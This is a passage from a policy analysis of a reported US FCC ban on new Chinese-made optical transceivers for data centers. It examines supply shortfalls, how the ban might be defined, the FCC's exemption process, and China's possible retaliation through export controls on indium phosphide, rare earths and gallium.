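| All sales by the three companies | $3.9 billion | 51% | 104% |

The share of new models would probably start low and rise as operators moved to faster networks. It would probably rise sooner if revised 800G and 1.6T modules counted as new. If only modules of 3.2T or faster counted as new, the share would be close to zero until 2028.

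These figures understate how much other suppliers would have to expand. "The rest" includes other Chinese companies, which a ban might also cover. If all the Chinese suppliers, with about 60% of revenue, had to stop selling, the others would need to sell 2.5 times as much as they do now. The Chinese share of modules is also higher than the Chinese share of revenue. Based on Counterpoint's estimate of units, the others would have to make almost three times as many modules as they do now.

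Demand is also growing. If the market grew by 50% while other suppliers were trying to replace the three Chinese companies, those suppliers would need to sell about three times as much as they did in early 2026, instead of the twice as much needed if demand stayed flat. Growth of 50% is a modest assumption, since the market more than doubled in the previous year.

A US ban, however, would affect only American purchases. Chinese companies could still sell elsewhere, and other suppliers could send more of their modules to the United States. In the extreme case, non-Chinese suppliers would sell their entire output, 40% of the world market by revenue, to American buyers. Those suppliers would then need to expand by only 25% if Americans bought half of the world's modules, or by 67% if Americans bought two-thirds.

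Nobody could arrange such a complete swap quickly. Suppliers have contracts with customers in other countries, and those customers would have to qualify Chinese modules as replacements. Some of the redirected modules would also be the wrong type. Still, the calculation shows that the 104% figure overstates the American problem if suppliers can redirect a large part of their sales.

Coherent plans to grow from $2.37 billion a quarter to $4 billion. The additional $1.6 billion or so would be twice the gap in the 20% case and about two-fifths of the gap if the three Chinese companies' sales stopped completely. But that growth is meant to meet orders Coherent expected anyway, and Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026) reports that the company sees no significant risk of oversupply through 2028. Coherent and its competitors would have to build more than they have announced to fill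 a gap caused by a ban.

### How long replacement would take, and at what price

The equipment vendors estimate that production in the United States would take two to three years for a rushed start and five to ten for the whole supply chain. The reported draft would not require US production, and the first extra modules from Malaysia or Thailand would take less time because factories and trained workers already exist there.

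Replacing the Chinese suppliers completely would more plausibly take years. Cignal AI expects that Fabrinet would need years to do it, and Coherent's recent growth also suggests a slow replacement. Coherent reported revenue of $2.05 billion for the June quarter, about $320 million more than in the previous quarter. If it kept adding that much every quarter, and all of the increase came from data center modules, it would need about three years to add the $3.9 billion that the three Chinese companies sold in early 2026. Other suppliers would also be growing, but much of the growth across all suppliers would go to meeting new demand.

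The 20% case looks manageable within about two years if suppliers start early and the FCC makes clear which models it will ban. Suppliers could add production lines at existing plants for modules that customers already use, and the laser expansions due by the end of 2027 would supply some of the parts. The 60% case would be much harder to meet in the same time because it would require a large increase in output on top of current growth, which has already left suppliers short of lasers and assembly capacity.

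American production would also cost more. The first vendor says manufacturers expect a premium of about 25%, while customers expect 5% to 7% and some want American-made equipment at the Chinese price. If customers refuse to pay more, the vendor expects people to "find ways around" the requirement.

The largest buyers could easily pay higher prices. A 25% premium on everything the three Chinese companies sold worldwide in the first quarter would come to about $1 billion, or about 0.6% of what Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent on capital projects in the second quarter. Modules from Southeast Asia should carry a smaller manufacturing premium. But during a shortage, sellers could charge whatever the most desperate buyer would pay, and the premium might be well over 25%.

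The first vendor's claim that a ban would "effectively halt" construction does not fit these figures. American data centers already buy non-Chinese modules from factories in Southeast Asia and could keep doing so. Later in the same interview, the vendor made the much weaker and more believable claim that the measures "would slow down for sure" the hyperscalers' construction.

If American buyers suddenly lost every module from Innolight and Eoptolink, they would still have perhaps 40% to 55% of their present supply, based on rough estimates of the two companies' share of American purchases. The shortage would be severe. Operators would have to postpone some clusters and build others with less network capacity, and a smaller company that was outbid for the remaining modules could have to stop construction altogether. A ban on new models would leave much more of the supply in place, at least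 in its first year or two.

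## Which products a ban would cover

The size of any shortage would depend on how the government worded the ban. Officials have not defined "new", "Chinese" or "transceiver", and each word has more than one plausible meaning. Within a day of the first Reuters report, industry officials told Hendel and Desrochers that they were anxious about the ban's scope.

"Chinese" could refer to the company that makes a module, including its affiliates, or to the country where the module is made. "New" could mean the next speed generation or any revision of an 800G or 1.6T design. "Transceiver" could mean only the finished plug-in module, or also its parts and any switch with built-in optics. Under the narrowest definitions, the ban would affect almost no purchases before 2028. Under the broadest, it could cover most of the new models that operators want to buy in 2027, including many from American suppliers.

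### What makes a module Chinese

It can be unclear whether a ban would cover a particular module. Cignal AI gives the example of a module sold under TeraHop, the brand Innolight uses outside China. The module has a Marvell signal-processing chip and Lumentum optics, and its final assembly takes place in Malaysia.

A rule that named Innolight would cover this TeraHop module, despite its brand and Malaysian factory, because the FCC reads each company name on the Covered List to include subsidiaries and affiliates. A rule against modules assembled in China would not cover it. The government could also count a module as Chinese if any major stage of its production, including design, took place in China. That definition would probably include this module, because Innolight is based in China and designs its own modules. A rule against all foreign-produced modules would cover it because it is assembled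 in Malaysia, whoever made the parts.

Cignal AI also asks what would happen if Cisco put its own label on a module made by Innolight. The entries for Huawei and ZTE cover equipment "produced or provided by" those companies. Similar wording would cover the relabeled module because Innolight would still be its producer. Enforcement would be harder because a customs officer might see only Cisco's name.

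The FCC has proposed rules on white labeling, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). The rules concern companies that sell equipment under their own brand when someone else has certified it. Transceivers probably do not need certification, so the rules might not cover them unless the FCC also began requiring certification for listed types of equipment.

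The table shows which new modules each of four possible rules would cover. "Yes" means the rule would cover the module, so the FCC could not authorize it without an exemption.

| New module | Named Chinese companies | Final assembly in China | Any major stage in China | All foreign production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraHop module from Malaysia | Yes | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Innolight module from China with a Cisco label | Yes, but hard to detect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
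| Coherent module from one of its plants in China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia module that Fabrinet assembles in Thailand | No | No | Probably no | Yes |
| American company's module from Texas, with mostly foreign parts | No | No | Probably no | Yes, if the rule counts parts |

A rule based on final assembly in China would be the easiest to evade. Innolight could do the last steps in Thailand and change nothing else. According to Counterpoint, final assembly and testing for American orders often already take place in Southeast Asia, so production of many modules would not have to move. The rule would also treat an American company worse than a Chinese one, because it would block new Coherent modules assembled in China but allow TeraHop modules assembled in Malaysia.

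A rule against all foreign production would affect more American companies than any other version of the ban. A company could avoid a rule aimed only at China by moving production to Thailand, but a rule against all foreign production would still cover it. Cignal AI's claim that any rule tied to country of origin is "straightforward to route around" is therefore true only of a rule aimed at one country.

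A ban on named companies would be harder to evade than a ban on assembly in China, but Innolight could still license its designs to a manufacturer it did not own. The FCC's drone listing of December 2025 shows how to address this. It covers foreign-made drones in general and, separately, equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel under a 2024 law. That law also extends to companies that have joint ventures or technology-sharing agreements with them, according to Mondaq's *In unexpected first of its kind action FCC adds all foreign produced*. A similar clause for Innolight and Eoptolink would make licensing less useful, although Chinese makers that the entry did not name could still sell new models.

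The definition should depend on which danger the government wants to reduce. A company-based rule is suited to reducing the risk of malicious firmware, and a location-based rule to reducing the risk of a Chinese export cutoff. A cutoff would stop Coherent's shipments from China, while TeraHop's Malaysian plant might keep running until it ran out of Chinese parts. A rule against all foreign production doesn't closely match either risk, but it would give companies the strongest reason to build factories in the United States.

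### How earlier listings defined foreign production

The FCC has listed four broad classes of equipment made in any foreign country: drones and their critical components in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the approach as "country-agnostic on its face" but widely understood to be aimed at China. An entry limited to transceivers made in China would therefore differ from these four.

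For inverters and robots, the government borrowed a test from the Buy American Act, a law on federal purchasing. In the inverter notice, the FCC (2026) treats a product as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the total cost of its parts. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

The router listing uses a broader definition. Baker McKenzie's *United States FCC adds foreign made routers to covered list* (2026) explains that a router counts as foreign if any major stage of production, including design and development, happens abroad, so a router assembled in the US can still count as foreign. Routers that American companies design at home but manufacture abroad are covered too, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*. An article in the National Law Review notes that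 the definition also seems to include routers made in American factories but designed in allied countries.

Few high-speed transceivers would pass the Buy American test. Chips make up more than half the cost of materials in Innolight's mainstream high-speed modules. A similar module built in Texas with only foreign-made chips would have less than 50% domestic parts by cost, even if every other part were American. Using Marvell or Broadcom chips would not necessarily help, because the test depends on where a part is made and both companies have most of their chips made in Taiwan.

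Morrison Foerster says that a commercially available off-the-shelf product can also qualify as domestic. In federal purchasing, such products generally have to be made in the United States but do not have to meet the threshold for parts, so a standard transceiver assembled in Texas might qualify. However, the FCC's inverter definition includes the 65% threshold and no explicit exception for off-the-shelf products. A transceiver entry with the same wording could exclude American-assembled modules.

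#### Why the FCC soon changed its entries

The FCC revised the inverter entry on 20 August, 23 days after issuing it and one day after the Pentagon sent a second national security determination. One change exempted inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic production. Congress had already denied that credit to products made with material assistance from certain foreign entities, and the Pentagon concluded that products eligible for it should count as domestic.

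The Pentagon also exempted inverters that cannot connect to the power grid, because it reasoned that their failure would have only local effects, whereas grid-connected inverters could threaten the wider power system. However, the revision also made clear that the entry covered inverters with wired connections as well as wireless ones.

The FCC changed the drone entry even sooner. Sixteen days after the listing, it exempted drones that passed the Buy American test or were on a Pentagon list of approved models (FCC, 2026). The exemptions were due to expire in January 2027, but the agency extended them by a year. In June it also exempted toy drones.

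The first version of a transceiver entry could therefore be much broader than the final one. Officials might exempt modules whose failure would do little damage, by analogy with off-grid inverters. That would make sense if they mainly feared sabotage of large AI clusters, but less sense if they feared spying, because the slow modules in small administrative networks are better suited to stealing passwords than the fast modules in a cluster.

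### How Conditional Approvals have worked

The main exemption from a production-location entry is a Conditional Approval. A notice from the FCC (2026) lists 40 companies that had received at least one by 9 September 2026.

| Equipment | Date of listing | First approval | Days between | Companies with approvals by 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and components | 22 December 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 85 | 18 |
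| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 22 | 21 |
| Advanced robots | 28 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 43 | 1 |
| Power inverters | 28 July 2026 | None by 9 September | At least 43 | 0 |

The robot definition covers even vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The first robot approval went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden machinery. The table does not show how many companies applied, so it is not enough to calculate an approval rate.

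According to Morrison Foerster, a company applying for approval must submit a detailed bill of materials, the origin of all components and firmware, and the identity of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. It must also submit a plan, with deadlines and planned spending, to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. The Pentagon considers the security risk of the product, the effect on the supply chain and the company's commitment to American production. An applicant that lies loses its approval and can never apply again.

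One approval can cover many products. The law firm Wiley writes in *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer Grade Routers Added to Covered List* that a company can apply for several types of router at once, and Netgear's first approval covered most of its home networking range. Transceiver production is fairly concentrated, so the government could approve the main non-Chinese suppliers with fewer approvals than it issued for routers in less than six months.

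Transceiver makers would find the commitment to American production harder to meet than the paperwork. Router approvals last up to 18 months, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FCC router rule signals shifting supply chain approach*. The equipment vendors estimate that a rushed start would take two to three years, so if transceiver approvals also lasted 18 months, a supplier would need at least one renewal before its factory was ready. By contrast, drone makers' approvals have had no end date since July, as long as the makers follow their plans.

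Most approvals have gone to companies from the United States and allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster. The router list also includes several Taiwanese companies, such as ASUS and Zyxel, but not TP-Link, a large brand founded in China. TeraHop could apply for approval of its Malaysian modules, but its chances would be poor. It would have to disclose that Innolight owns it, and the Pentagon, which decided every approval in the September notice, has named Innolight as a Chinese military company.

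### Whether transceivers would follow the same pattern

Arnold & Porter expects the Covered List entry for transceivers to resemble the previous four. If so, the firm says, it would probably cover any foreign-produced transceiver regardless of who made it, including modules that American companies design at home and assemble abroad. In support, the firm notes that the FCC has proposed reorganizing the list around production location. It also expects Conditional Approvals to be available.

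Cignal AI, however, says Reuters "seems to hint" that the measure would cover products based on which company makes them rather than where they are made. A company-based rule would fit the Senate bill and the Pentagon's listing of Innolight.

Reuters's wording leaves unclear whether the ban would depend on where a transceiver is made or on the nationality of the company that makes it. The November story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), first describes a plan to bar imports "from China", which suggests a rule based on location. Its next sentence refers to new models of "Chinese optical transceivers", which could mean those made by Chinese companies or those made in China.

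Sources in the August story, as relayed by the Shanghai news site Guancha, described a ban with exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers. This favors Arnold & Porter's reading, because those suppliers would not need exemptions from a rule that named only Chinese companies. They would need them under a rule based on where products are made, since Coherent makes some of its products in China and most other suppliers assemble their modules outside the United States.

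The two readings could lead to similar results. If the government listed all foreign-made transceivers and then approved Coherent, Lumentum and Nvidia but not Innolight or Eoptolink, it would in effect have banned the Chinese companies. But the American companies would be worse off than under a company-based ban, because they would have to promise domestic factories and might have to renew their approvals.

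The timing of the approvals would also matter much more for transceivers than for drones. A listing of all foreign-made modules would block nearly every new model, not only Chinese ones, until the first approvals arrived. If transceiver makers had to wait 85 days, as drone makers did, operators could buy only existing models and the few new ones that counted as American. The government could avoid this delay by granting approvals on the day of the listing, which it did not do for any of the four earlier classes.

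### What counts as new

The reported 3.2T threshold would limit "new" products to a new speed generation, while the FCC's usual approach would count any model or variant not authorized before the listing. Morrison Foerster warns that the risk lies in "refresh cycles, not current inventory."

Suppose TeraHop has an 800G module on sale before the listing. Operators could keep buying it under either definition. If TeraHop then switched to a cheaper laser, the revised module would remain lawful under a 3.2T threshold. Under the usual approach, it would need a new authorization, which the listing would prevent TeraHop from getting. A 3.2T module would be new under both definitions.

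Even a firmware update to an existing module could require a waiver. The FCC's waiver for routers originally ran only until 1 March 2027. Its waiver for inverters and robots, issued on the day they were listed, covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", a condition that fits a home device better than a module in a data center. A transceiver waiver would need different wording to be of much use to cloud companies.

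A waiver for firmware updates would weaken a ban based on fear of malicious firmware, since Innolight could keep sending updates for modules already in use. Without the waiver, though, operators could not fix known faults. The FCC could limit the risk by allowing only updates that the operator or an independent laboratory had tested.

### Finished modules and their parts

The government could model its definition of "transceiver" on either the router entry or the drone entry. The router entry lists finished routers, while the drone entry lists critical components as well as drones, including cameras, batteries, motors and ground control stations. If the government followed the drone entry, it could list lasers, signal-processing chips and packaged optical parts along with finished modules.

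*FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, DIGITIMES, 2026) describes an FCC framework that is already moving toward this kind of control and considers chips, firmware and design ownership as well as finished products. But the July component rule applies only to parts from named companies, so an entry based on where transceivers are made would itself have to list the parts.

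A ban on Chinese parts would hurt the companies expected to replace Innolight. Cignal AI says that much of the packaging, along with the base materials and simpler optical components, comes from China. Coherent or Fabrinet might be allowed to sell a module made in Malaysia but be unable to get the parts for it. A ban on all foreign parts would be harsher, because it would also cover the lasers that Lumentum makes in Japan.

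The definition would also have to deal with active optical cables, which have a transceiver permanently attached at each end. They do the same job as two modules and a fiber, so buyers could switch to them on short links if the rule covered only separate modules.

### Co-packaged optics

A rule about transceivers would not clearly cover co-packaged optics. The optical engine, which converts electrical signals to light, is inside the switch, so there may be no separate transceiver to authorize. The lasers are usually in a separate plug-in module at the front of the switch, where they stay cooler and technicians can replace them.

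Whether the ban covered the switch would depend on the form of the listing:

- If the entry covered only plug-in transceivers made in China, a switch with a Chinese optical engine would probably fall outside it.
- If the entry also listed optical engines as critical components, the engine would be covered, and the FCC would need to say whether a switch that contained one was covered too.
- If the entry named Innolight, the July component rule would block a new switch containing an Innolight optical engine, provided the engine had logic circuits.

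Cignal AI expects a ban on new designs to extend to laser modules assembled in China. These modules are not strictly transceivers. They supply steady light and neither send nor receive data, so they cannot read the traffic. But a module that failed on command could cut off every link that depended on its light. The government would therefore have a good reason to include them if it was concerned about sabotage, but almost none if it was concerned only about spying.

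Some companies are developing an intermediate design called near-packaged optics, which puts the optical engine on the circuit board next to the switch chip. Lee and Cheng describe the two designs as competing for high-speed connections. A near-packaged engine is easier to sell as a separate part, so the FCC could more easily treat it as a transceiver.

If the ban left out built-in optics, companies could avoid it by moving the optics from the front of the switch to the inside. This would matter most under a 3.2T threshold, because operators might be adopting co-packaged optics by the time the ban affected their purchases.

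The inverter entry shows one way to close the gap, but its wording would be too broad for switches. It covers any grid-connected inverter that contains a communications component or is "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" one. Almost every data center switch has sockets designed to accept transceivers, so the same wording could cover nearly all of them. The FCC could instead define a transceiver as a device that converts data between electrical signals and light, and state that this includes optical engines inside other equipment, but it would have to list the separate laser modules by name.

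## How China has responded and what it could withhold

The effects of a ban would also depend on how Beijing responded. In August the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed its interests, according to Cignal AI. In November the embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing state power to suppress Chinese companies, and promised to safeguard those companies' lawful rights, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. The embassy did not name anything China would withhold in the quoted parts of either statement.

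The November wording is milder, and it came just after China extended its trade truce with the United States and about a week before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. But Reuters quoted only a sentence or two each time, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Chinese state newspapers have mostly argued that a ban would hurt Americans. Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) claims that US companies could not replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. The claim holds for the total volume, but the reported draft covers only new models. Global Times' *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026) cites Microsoft's lobbying as a sign that American technology companies are often among the first to suffer when US-China supply chains are threatened.

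### What the manufacturers told investors

On 5 August, reporters posing as investors phoned the main Chinese suppliers. Innolight's office replied that the FCC had issued no such restriction and that the company would not comment on rumors, according to 华尔街见闻's *A股“易中天”集体回应美国光模块禁令*. Eoptolink said the news had no authoritative source yet and promised an announcement if the effect became large enough to require one. TFC Optical said the news mainly affected market sentiment, since the company sells parts to module makers. TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026) adds that TFC was still assessing the potential impact. None of these replies addressed existing models or the size of the companies' American sales.

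Innolight told investors on a call with over 100 institutions on 23 August that more of its capacity for new products, including near-packaged optics, would be overseas, according to 财经. It expected most of the plants it was expanding to be ready in 2027, and it had raised about $7 billion in Hong Kong in July, partly to pay for them. Customers who used to order about three months ahead had already placed orders for 2027.

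On 23 October, after sharp moves in its share price, Innolight issued a notice saying that some important overseas customers had also given clear guidance on what they would need in 2028. The company expected demand for 800G and 1.6T modules to keep growing quickly and was spending more on developing 3.2T. The notice does not mention the FCC. It is good evidence that customers had not left Innolight by the autumn, but many of the 2027 orders are probably for models that would remain legal after a listing, and guidance for 2028 is not a firm order.

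Chinese customs can stop a module from leaving Suzhou, but to stop one from leaving a Chinese company's plant in Thailand, Beijing would have to block exports of the parts or order the company not to ship it.

### What China could withhold

China controls sensitive exports mainly through licenses. Exporters of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, must apply to the commerce ministry and identify the final user. The ministry can refuse the application or delay its decision. In *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group says Beijing need not block finished optical products when it can "slow or condition" exports of the materials used to make them. Delays are also harder to protest than a ban because nobody announces them.

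| Material or part | China's position | Chinese controls in early December 2026 | Time to replace Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indium metal | 70% of world output in 2024 | Not on the 2025 control list, but buyers report closer checks | Probably short for lasers, which need little of it |
| Indium phosphide wafers | At most about half of world output | License required since February 2025 | Two to three years for a new plant |
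| Rare earths for optical isolators | About 70% of mining and 90% of refining | License required for seven elements since April 2025; wider rules suspended until 10 January 2027 | Years for new refineries, though stockpiles could cover the gap |
| Gallium | Nearly all primary production | Ban on exports to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 | Years |
| Packaging and passive parts | Large, but no reliable figure | No specific control reported | Perhaps months to two years |

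#### Indium and indium phosphide

Chen and Mo take the 70% figure for indium from the US Geological Survey. The figure overstates China's hold on lasers, because the indium phosphide wafers that laser makers need contain very little indium. A six-inch wafer about two-thirds of a millimeter thick contains roughly 45 grams. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, that would be $45 of metal in a wafer that sells for $5,000. Most indium goes into displays, and laser makers could easily outbid display makers for what they need.

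China's export controls focus on the later stages of the indium supply chain. According to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), the list China issued in February 2025 covers indium phosphide, indium compounds used to grow crystal layers, and the related production technology. Indium metal is not on the list, but *China Tightens Export Scrutiny On Indium, Raising Fears Of Supply Chain Restrictions* (Free Press Journal) reports that buyers have faced slower approvals and more customs checks.

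No more than about half of the world's indium phosphide wafers come from China. Sumitomo Electric of Japan and AXT, an American company that makes most of its wafers in China, together make almost 80%. AXT is the smaller of the two, so its share is below 40%. JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10%, which leaves little more than 10% for all other companies, including any Chinese ones. China's share of the wafers for sale may be higher, because Sumitomo reportedly uses much of its own output.

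AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits only in June 2025, about four months after the controls began, and in May 2026 the company still called permits its most significant challenge. The controls also disrupted wafer supplies to two Taiwanese customers, VPEC and LandMark, in 2025. Chen and Mo report that the average price of a six-inch wafer has risen 250% to $5,000, which implies a starting price of about $1,400. Demand from AI data centers was also rising fast, so the controls cannot explain the whole increase.

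The missing wafers matter much more than the price increase, because a laser maker cannot make lasers without them. If a wafer yielded 10,000 working lasers, a figure assumed for illustration, the increase would add about 36 cents to each laser and less than $3 to a module with eight of them.

Beijing has loosened the controls when relations with Washington have improved. American negotiators raised the permit delays before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, and Coherent's Jim Anderson joined the business delegation partly to do the same. Later that month China began approving a new batch of exports, but *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the relief was limited. In August, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported some further easing but still a severe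 shortage. The timing suggests that China uses permits as a bargaining chip, but neither government has published any terms.

Buyers have few quick alternatives. Analysts told Chen and Mo that a new wafer plant usually takes two to three years. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April, which leaves less supply for other buyers. Coherent's expansion in Texas mostly adds capacity to turn wafers into lasers, so the company will need more wafers.

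A complete embargo would also hurt Innolight. Chinese companies have only a small share of the capacity to make the scarcest lasers, so Chinese module makers rely on foreign laser plants that need these same wafers. Innolight said on its August call that laser chips were among the parts in short supply. Beijing could limit the damage by approving wafer exports to a plant in Japan and refusing them to one in Texas, though it could not easily control where the finished lasers went.

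China's restraint will probably weaken as its companies make more of their own wafers and lasers, because cutting off supplies to foreign laser plants will then hurt China less. Yunnan Germanium is expanding its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year, and Guangdong Xiandao has a project to produce 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystal a year.

#### Rare earths in optical isolators

Cignal AI calls China's rare earth controls "a strong card" and is right that they could cut off the supply of optical isolators. It says they could also cut off indium phosphide production, but indium is not a rare earth, and China controls indium phosphide under a separate list.

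An isolator lets light through in only one direction, which stops reflections from traveling back into the laser and making its output unstable. It contains a thin garnet crystal that rotates the light's polarization in a magnetic field. The garnet often contains terbium or gadolinium, and the magnet may contain samarium. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including these three.

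Those licenses roughly tripled European terbium prices within about a month. China's exports of rare earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and several carmakers stopped production lines. Shipments recovered after the two governments reached an understanding in June, but the license requirement stayed. The pause described in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) applies to the wider rules that China announced in October 2025.

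Optics companies are in a better position than carmakers because they need so little rare-earth material. The garnet crystal in an isolator, at one millimeter square and 0.4 millimeters thick, weighs about 3 milligrams. At the early-2026 rate, the industry ships about 80 million modules of 400G and above a year. If every module had four isolators, a year's crystals would weigh about a tonne. Even if manufacturers wasted nine-tenths of the material, the industry or a government could stockpile the ten tonnes needed. Withholding rare earths is therefore a weaker threat than withholding wafers, provided someone builds the stockpile before a cutoff.

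Gallium is used in the lasers of cheap short-range modules and in the base on which isolator garnet is grown. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, but a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

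#### Packaging, passive parts and finished modules

There is much less evidence about packaging and passive parts, such as the lenses, filters and fiber connectors that guide light without using power. Cignal AI says they come largely from China but gives no share, and no earlier cutoff shows what would happen if China withheld them. Most are made of ordinary glass, ceramic and metal, so other countries could produce them, but new suppliers would need tooling, trained workers and customers' approval. 虎嗅 estimates that changing module suppliers would take 18 to 24 months, and replacing suppliers of these simpler parts would probably take no longer.

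Beijing could also use its export control list and its "unreliable entities" list to target individual companies. It could, for example, cut Coherent off from controlled materials without restricting other companies. China has suspended measures against 16 American companies on one list and 11 on the other until 10 January.

China could do the most immediate harm by withholding finished modules, because data center operators would still be buying existing Chinese models under a US ban on new ones. Withholding them would also put at risk Innolight's American sales, about $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

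### Tariffs and the trade truce

Washington has twice held back from restricting Chinese transceivers. It left them out of the 2025 tariffs by excluding a whole customs category, which also includes routers and other data equipment. The exclusion shows that officials wanted to avoid raising the price of electronics, but it doesn't show that they had judged transceivers safe. Courts have since struck down the tariffs imposed under emergency powers. The administration plans to replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices, and the old exclusion may not carry over.

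The administration also shelved the Commerce Department's limits on Chinese data center equipment after Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Cignal AI cites both decisions as reasons to doubt that a transceiver ban will happen. The doubt is reasonable, but since the truce began, the FCC has listed four classes of foreign-made equipment and the Pentagon has named Innolight a military company, and China still extended the truce.

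On 23 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a short extension of the trade truce, to 10 January, but would not promise a larger deal by then, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. In China's view, the extra time would provide a stable setting for cooperation, according to the Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

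China began its side of the extension on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and a 10% tariff in place, and continued its waivers for certain critical minerals. A $60 billion package of mutual tariff cuts remained unfinished. China also warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in light of any new American tariffs under Section 301.

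Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "strategic stability". Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the coming tests of the relationship.

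The timing would make it easy for China to retaliate. US officials hoped to publish the transceiver measure before the end of 2026, which would put it within weeks of both Chinese deadlines. Beijing could respond without new measures by letting the mineral waivers lapse on 10 January and the gallium ban return on 27 January, and it could blame Washington for both.

### Whether the leverage makes a ban self-defeating

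Opponents can argue that a ban would remove Chinese modules and also some American ones, because it would provoke China into blocking materials that replacement suppliers need. If operators switched from Innolight to Coherent and Lumentum, those companies would need more indium phosphide, and China could delay the permits for it. TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, warns that Chinese limits on indium phosphide wafers, or on wafers that already carry laser layers, could worsen the shortage.

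Cignal AI goes further, saying that the United States "has limited leverage" and could not respond if China withheld key components. But the same sentence calls the situation "mutually assured destruction", which implies that both sides have leverage and is closer to the truth. Washington could restrict the American chips in Innolight's modules, and Innolight told investors in August that the most advanced signal-processing chips were already in tight supply. The United States would lose Chinese modules if it restricted those chips, just as China would lose lasers if it withheld wafers.

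Supporters of a ban can reply that US restraint has not secured the supply of materials. China began controlling indium phosphide exports 18 months before anyone reported the FCC draft, when Washington had placed no restriction on Chinese transceivers. China can already slow American data centers by restricting wafer exports, and it would have more power over them if it also supplied most of the modules.

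That is a good argument for reducing dependence, but a module ban would leave American dependence on Chinese wafers, rare earths and passive parts in place. It would also make American operators rely more on the companies most exposed to wafer permits. Wafer plants outside China and stocks of rare earths would reduce Beijing's leverage whether or not the FCC acted, and would provoke Beijing much less.

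An immediate ban would take effect while wafers are scarce and the Chinese waivers are about to expire. A ban with a 3.2T threshold would leave time to prepare, but perhaps not enough. Production of 3.2T modules is due to ramp up in 2028, but a wafer plant begun in early 2027 would open between early 2029 and early 2030. Until then, expansions already under way in Japan and elsewhere would have to supply the wafers.
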